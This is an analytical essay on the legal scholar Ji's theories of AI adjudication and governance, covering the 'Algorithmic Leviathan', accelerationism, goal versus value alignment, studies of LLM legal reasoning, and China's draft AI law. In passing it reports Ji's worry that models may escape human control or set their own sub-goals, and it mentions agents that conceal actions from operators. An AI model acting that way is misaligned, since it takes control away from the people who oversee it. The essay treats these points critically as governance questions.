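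Ji also proposes ranking topics partly by how often general clauses and principles appear in legal arguments and judgments, in the mass media and in online opinion. Ji models this on Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. The proposal partly fits Ji's theory, which bases a judgment's authority on agreement. But Ji means agreement reached after people have heard each other's reasons, and a count of mentions measures only attention. Anyone with enough accounts can raise the count, and so can the state in China, which lacks independent media. In the same article, Ji warns that people discussing risk exaggerate dramatic dangers and overlook larger ones, and recommends more expert discussion as a remedy. Counting mentions would add the same distortion to the weights.

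Ji argues that legal experts must supervise the learning process, and that the system must leave enough opportunity for interpretation and argument to prevent algorithmic dictatorship. Ji supports this with an old puzzle about a teacher of rhetoric whose pupil will pay the second half of the fee after winning a first case. The teacher sues for the money, and each side can claim that it wins whatever the court decides. Ji connects such self-referring rules with Alan Turing's halting problem, the result that no program can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, and concludes that a legal system needs some openness. The analogy doesn't prove this, since a human judge faces the same puzzle and still has to rule. The practical case for supervision is stronger, because somebody must choose the links, scores and weights. Ji doesn't say who would appoint the experts or how a litigant could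 challenge them.

### What language models have changed

Ji expected a leap in quality if deep learning could draw on images, behaviour and language. That leap has happened for language. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 model set-ups on both of Ji's obstacles. In the frame task, the model had to guide a visitor to a library and decide which of ten pieces of information, from blooming mimosa to a building about to collapse, mattered for the route. Then a path closed and the visitor added a trip to a museum. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60 over five trials, while several small models scored close to zero. The evidence is thin because the task used only one scenario and another language model graded the answers, but a program stuck considering endless possibilities could not have done what o3 did.

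Oka's grounding task, on which o3 averaged 56.6, is less convincing. Oka described an imaginary object, the "kluben", as warm, soft, elastic and light-absorbing, and asked for a story about it and an account of its inner traits. This tests whether a model can use a new word coherently, whereas Harnad asked how words connect to the world. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that the models bypass the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. That may work well in law, because statutes, contracts and judgments are themselves human texts.

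The models' legal work has improved too, though unevenly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a 2025 test on the Polish National Appeal Chamber's qualifying exam, models averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning. One examiner complained that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". By August 2026, the best model had scored nearly 89% on LegalBench, a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, according to Ho and Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026). In a blinded study they describe, professors of contract law preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in about 75% of comparisons. But when Ho and Martin asked a model a question containing a made-up holding, it accepted the holding and reasoned from it. In an adversarial hearing, the other side could point out the error.

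Weighing values is a different problem. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. Sympathy had swayed the human judges at the margins, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by Posner. In another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply, AI models made no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

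In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference, and asking them to predict what a judge would decide made them only somewhat less rigid. For these three models, Ji was right that weighing values is harder for software than applying rules, though newer models may do better.

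If argument matters as much as Ji thinks, a judge must also be open to persuasion without simply rewarding the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 model set-ups judged randomly paired arguments in 24,000 trials. Each advocate argued for either side at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, the range was 63% to over 90%.

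All 20 set-ups therefore responded to argument, which is more than Ji expected of software in 2019. It is harder to say whether they did so for good reasons. A human judge should also side more often with the better argument, and Suttle and Lillis point out that a model may seem independent only because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. The differences between models are a more practical worry. If the strongest advocate beats the weakest 65% of the time before one model and 90% before another, the court's choice of software affects how much a party gains from having a better lawyer.

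The choice of software can also determine in advance how values are weighed. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other party would receive full compensation. Given the same facts and a user who was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. In effect, each system weighs keeping promises against economic gain differently, and nobody has published the weights. A model can explain its advice if asked, but Posner cautions in the lecture that the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Ji's value function, though clumsy, has an advantage here, because if its weights were printed in the judgment, the shop's lawyer could argue that fairness should have counted for more.

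## How does Ji think powerful AI should be governed?

Ji wants people to have much the same protection against algorithms outside the courts as inside them, with rules on who may set a system's goals, who can inspect it and how people can challenge what it does. Ji sets out this view in an article on sovereignty, an essay on accelerationism and a 2026 speech in Shanghai, which aren't fully consistent. In the article Ji makes shared values a condition of fair procedure, while in the speech, as UNU reports it, Ji tries to do without them.

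### How technology weakens the state and strengthens it

Ji's *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, dated 2024 and published in 2025, starts from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who called the all-powerful state "Leviathan". In Hobbes's theory, people agree with one another to obey a ruler, who is not a party to the agreement and so can't breach it. Ji thinks such a state endangers individuals and stifles innovation, and he credits Western Europe and the United States with restraining it through rights and the separation of powers. China first encountered the Western legal order through unequal treaties and foreign jurisdiction on its own soil, so sovereignty became a defence against outsiders. Ji sees a lasting tension between protecting the state and limiting it.

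Online platforms were the first digital challenge to this order. American law largely freed them from liability for what their users posted, and Ji compares the power they gained to that of the East India Company. In China, Alibaba's Sesame Credit score affected whether people could rent a car or buy insurance. The Supreme People's Court signed an agreement with Sesame Credit (in 2015, according to Ji) to use data on people's assets, spending and movements in enforcing judgments. Beijing turned against the large platforms in 2020 but went on supporting the platform economy. Ji fears an alliance between the government and the platforms, which would leave individuals little room for choice.

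Ji takes seriously the idea that blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep without a central operator, could let a "sovereign individual" control their own identity, money and data. But domination can persist without a central operator. Ji observes that in blockchain games that allow bots, some players install them on many computers and monopolise the game's resources. Ji calls these groups "privatised Algorithmic Leviathans".

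Large language models arrived next, and by Ji's figures China had 79 of them by May 2023 and 238 by the end of October. Ji worries that they will manipulate users, confidently state falsehoods, infringe copyright and leak secrets. Ji also fears that they may escape human control. Programmers no longer specify which features of the data a model should use, so in Ji's view the model shapes itself and may set its own sub-goals. This doesn't follow, because a network can learn which patterns in a text matter without acquiring any goals. The concern is better founded in the later speech, where Ji applies it to AI agents that carry out long tasks across several platforms with little supervision.

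The same technologies also strengthen the state. Ji uses the term "Algorithmic Leviathan" for AI-driven power that states and their laws must confront, and in China the main example is the state itself. Ji sees some benefit in the Chinese system, because rules fixed in software can shield judges from outside interference and restrain officials. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the state used pop-up warnings and red health codes to "electronically shackle" certain groups. In Shanghai's 2022 lockdown, residents organised their own food deliveries and testing, so Ji sees state power and self-organisation growing side by side. Ji draws on the surveillance scholar David Lyon to explain that people accepted this surveillance because it offered them care and safety as well as control.

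An incident in Zhengzhou in June 2022, which Ji doesn't discuss, shows the danger more clearly. Officials there gave red codes to 1,317 bank depositors, many of whom wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. The codes had nothing to do with infection. The city's disciplinary authorities later punished five officials, but the depositors had no hearing before the restriction took effect.

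China's responses to what Ji calls private "monsters" have mostly increased the state's own power. Beijing used antitrust law against the platforms. In 2016, the city of Guiyang proposed a "sovereign blockchain", which keeps the shared ledger but lets the government monitor it and intervene. For language models, the science ministry began linking the country's supercomputing centres in 2023, and the state promotes general-purpose models on which companies can build. Ji accepts that this avoids wasteful duplication but says it also strengthens the centralising power of the Algorithmic Leviathan. He therefore thinks that regulating companies is not enough and that the regulator needs a check too.

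### A compact and two kinds of due process

Ji wants two forms of due process to act as a check on powerful AI. Legal due process consists of the institutions that let people argue a case freely and as equals, and Ji insists that a computer procedure cannot replace it. Technical due process applies to the code. Ji asks who writes the code, who controls the writers, whether anyone must justify it beforehand or correct it afterwards, and what limits apply to digital surveillance. Ji cites the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argued in a 2008 article on "technological due process" that agencies using automated systems should keep audit trails showing how the systems reached each decision.

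In Zhengzhou, technical due process would have meant a record of who turned each depositor's code red and under which rule. Legal due process would have meant notice, a reason and a way to appeal. The depositors needed both, because they could have used the record only if they got a hearing, and without it officials at that hearing could have blamed the computer.

Ji also hopes that different AI systems can check one another, but gives no example. The idea would work only if the systems were independent, and the shared computing and base models that Ji describes would make independence harder to achieve.

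Ji thinks procedures also need a "basic consensus in society" to supply the values behind their design. Ji looks for one in the UN's Global Digital Compact, which rests on universal human rights, and describes it as a possible new social contract against the union of sovereignty and algorithms. Ji was writing before states adopted the Compact in September 2024. It isn't legally binding, and its parties are governments, so it leaves a problem like the one Ji finds in Hobbes. A depositor with a red code can't enforce it against officials in Zhengzhou without a domestic court willing to rule against them. Ji admits it remains to be seen how the digital rule of law can restrain the Algorithmic Leviathan.

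### Accelerationism, from Nick Land to Washington

Ji's essay *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, grew out of a forum at the University of Hong Kong in October 2025. It discusses a set of related views that technological change should speed up even if existing institutions break. Ji thinks legal theorists have paid these views too little attention.

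The British philosopher Nick Land developed an early form of the idea in the 1990s. He described technology and capitalism as driving each other towards a singularity, a point at which machines surpass humans and the modern state dissolves. The movement later split. On the left, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued in 2013 that capitalism was holding technology back and that faster progress could serve social change. Land had by then moved to the right and allied himself with Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer and blogger.

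Land's 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" turned Yarvin's ideas into a political programme. Both men regard the media, universities and educated elites as a kind of established church, "the Cathedral", which presents democracy as a universal value. They want to replace democracy with a state that a chief executive runs like a company, and they admire Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. Citizens who disliked the management could leave. Land ranks this "exit" above "voice", meaning protest and democratic argument, and treats it as the only universal human right. Ji calls it a paradox that libertarians end up supporting corporate dictatorship. His own theory depends on voice, since it bases legal authority on the exchange of reasons.

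Ji suggests that Land, who moved to Shanghai after leaving Warwick University in 1998, found an accelerationist way out of Western modernity in the city's skyscrapers, smart-city projects and World AI Conference. The conference was first held in 2018, too late to have inspired Land's "The Dark Enlightenment". Still, a state that uses technology to deliver efficiency but gives citizens little say is close to the Algorithmic Leviathan that Ji describes in China.

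A newer strand, effective accelerationism, took shape after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Its supporters want to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) as fast as possible. They present acceleration as a consequence of the laws of physics. Ji treats the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as the movement's basic text.

According to Ji, accelerationism entered the White House in January 2025. Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on Elon Musk's advice to cut the federal bureaucracy, much as Musk had cut Twitter's staff. Yarvin was a guest at an inauguration party, and Vice President JD Vance had spoken approvingly of Yarvin and the investor Peter Thiel. Ji also sees effective accelerationism, to varying degrees, in three policy documents: a House bill of May 2025 that would have banned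 state and local AI regulation for ten years, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and its legislative framework of March 2026. Yarvin's invitation and Vance's remarks show that these thinkers had access, but competition with China and lobbying by companies could also explain the policies.

Later events only partly fit Ji's account. Ji mentions that the House passed the ten-year ban but not that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The White House kept trying to block state AI laws, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Musk left DOGE in May 2025, and by November the head of the federal personnel office said it no longer existed as a centralised body.

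The release controls of mid-2026 are harder to reconcile with an accelerationist White House. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare, an American legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. Ji anticipated this change better in a footnote than in the main text. In the footnote, Ji records that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, released in April, had shown an alarming ability to find software flaws and that American agencies were beginning to intervene.

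Ji closes by asking whether "broligarchy", the merging of male technology leaders with state power, is the hallmark of a "Washington Consensus 2.0". The original Washington Consensus was a set of free-market reforms that American and international institutions urged on indebted countries from the late 1980s. Ji doesn't say what the new version would require of other countries. So far the answer looks closer to no, because the Senate rejected the ban and the administration itself restricted new models. Ji names Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the five leading "geeks" of the broligarchy, yet Anthropic was the company that had to withdraw its models.

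Ji spends nearly all of the essay diagnosing problems. His only recommendation is that AI research should look beyond technology and industry to changes in social norms, the state and the law.

### Can goal alignment avoid disputes about values?

Ji's proposals are more specific in the Shanghai speech, at least in UNU's account of it. UNU describes three regional models and reports that none is sufficient alone. The European Union puts regulation first, using binding law, which protects data but burdens smaller firms. The United States relies on flexible rules and voluntary compliance, which has helped innovation but left regulation fragmented and large companies influential. China combines three basic statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information with flexible tools such as data exchanges and the filing of algorithms with regulators.

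UNU published this in May 2026, weeks before the US government forced Anthropic's models off the market, so the American part soon needed revision. The European examples are laws on data and platforms and don't include the EU's AI Act of 2024.

How countries are grouped also depends on what one compares. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, a comparison of AI regimes, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) group China with Britain. Both countries support the industry while supervising it closely, write rules for particular technologies, and have one regulator take the lead among several. This is encouraging for Ji because it suggests countries with very different politics can use similar methods.

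Ji's main proposal, which relies on that possibility, is to pursue goal alignment rather than value alignment. Goal alignment means making AI predictable, auditable, controllable and safe whatever the local values. Value alignment means making AI follow shared moral values. Ji objects that values differ across civilisations, and that a single global ethic would be fragile in theory and divisive in practice.

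But somebody has to choose the goals. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes Chinese rules that require filing and security assessments for recommendation algorithms able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. If such an algorithm reliably hid posts calling for a strike, an auditor could confirm that it was predictable and under control. One government might count that as safety and another as censorship, and no audit could settle which was right. "Controllable" also leaves open who should have control, since the company, the state and the user may all want it. Safety thresholds are value judgements too. A limit on sending medical records abroad, for example, weighs patients' privacy against the benefits of research.

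Goal alignment therefore moves the dispute over values into the choice of goals and thresholds. A defender of Ji could reply that this is progress, because people can ask for the reasons behind a written threshold, test whether it works and change it later. That is much harder with a general appeal to "human values". Governments could set different limits on what a system may do and still agree on how to test it, log its actions and shut it down, since few of them want an agent that conceals its actions from its operator.

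The reply works well between states. Inside a state, it works only if the people affected can challenge the threshold, and the right to do so is a value that some governments reject. Ji accepted this in the sovereignty article, arguing that procedures need a basic consensus and that the UN's Compact provides one based on human rights. The two positions are compatible if Ji means that countries must agree on a few procedural rights but can differ on the rest. Goal alignment would then still require some moral agreement, but less than value alignment does.

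### Who would do the governing?

UNU reports a division of tasks among governments, companies and international organisations. Governments would set the legal minimum, including thresholds for sending data abroad, lists of restricted data, and rules that hold companies accountable for their algorithms. Companies would build these requirements into their products and internal audits, using technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. International organisations would harmonise standards and arrange for countries to recognise one another's certificates. Governments and companies would also jointly run regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test new systems under supervision.

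The scheme would help companies, which may otherwise have to prove the same thing to several regulators. It does less to address the Algorithmic Leviathan. Ji treats the state as a danger in the sovereignty article, but here governments write the rules and oversee compliance, and UNU's account gives no separate role to courts or to the people a system affects. The scheme would have given the depositors in Zhengzhou no more protection than they had in 2022. It needs the legal due process of the earlier article, with a court or another independent body that can order the government to correct its systems.

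The international part has made some progress. On 6 November 2026, Chinese lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The organization could coordinate standards and certification, provided its members let outsiders inspect their systems.

Ji expects all this to take decades, as the legal response to the Industrial Revolution did. That is plausible for institutions, but workers and the public suffered much of the harm while the industrial rules were developing. Waiting looks risky, since recorded AI safety incidents rose by more than 55% in 2025, according to UNU's own figures. Sandboxes and audits could begin sooner, though UNU gives no timetable for them.

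### Sun Xiaoxia and China's AI law

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for the digital rule of law, spoke at the same Hong Kong forum and offers lawmakers a more direct way to sort AI systems. Sun's essay on Chinese AI legislation, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), separates what a system can do from how well it understands and judges. Sun thinks much of the risk comes from a mismatch between these abilities and the task. For example, a powerful model that can't explain its decisions may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital.

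Sun therefore opposes building a law around a list of risks. People tend to imagine bias, job losses and runaway superintelligence arriving together, although each depends on different conditions. Sun also criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by their field of use and its consequences. This approach may overregulate immature systems and underregulate highly autonomous ones that work across fields.

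Sun proposes different priorities for four kinds of field:

- In courts and education, human judgement comes before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and military uses, both performance and judgement must meet strict safety standards.
- In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and due process come first.
- In media and industry, efficiency may lead, as long as systems respect copyright, truthfulness and workers' rights.

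This is still a classification by field, so it is closer to the European approach than Sun suggests. It is distinctive because it also measures a system's maturity, based on its reasoning, its explanations, its ability to apply knowledge in new areas and its correction of its own mistakes. Regulators and companies will disagree about those measurements, and Ji's procedures would help settle their disputes. Ji's regulators could in turn use Sun's categories to decide where to be strict. The two differ on values, because Sun thinks a law may require value alignment of AI.

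Sun's institute helped produce a 99-article expert draft of an AI law, which Zhejiang University released on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The draft has no legal force. Scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it protects users' rights while responding to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many steps before launch.

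China has no national AI law yet. The legislature's 2026 plan provides for drafting work and a review "as circumstances allow", as quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law, according to 财新网 (Caixin). In the Caixin essay of June 2026, Ji calls for legislation specifically on AI agents.
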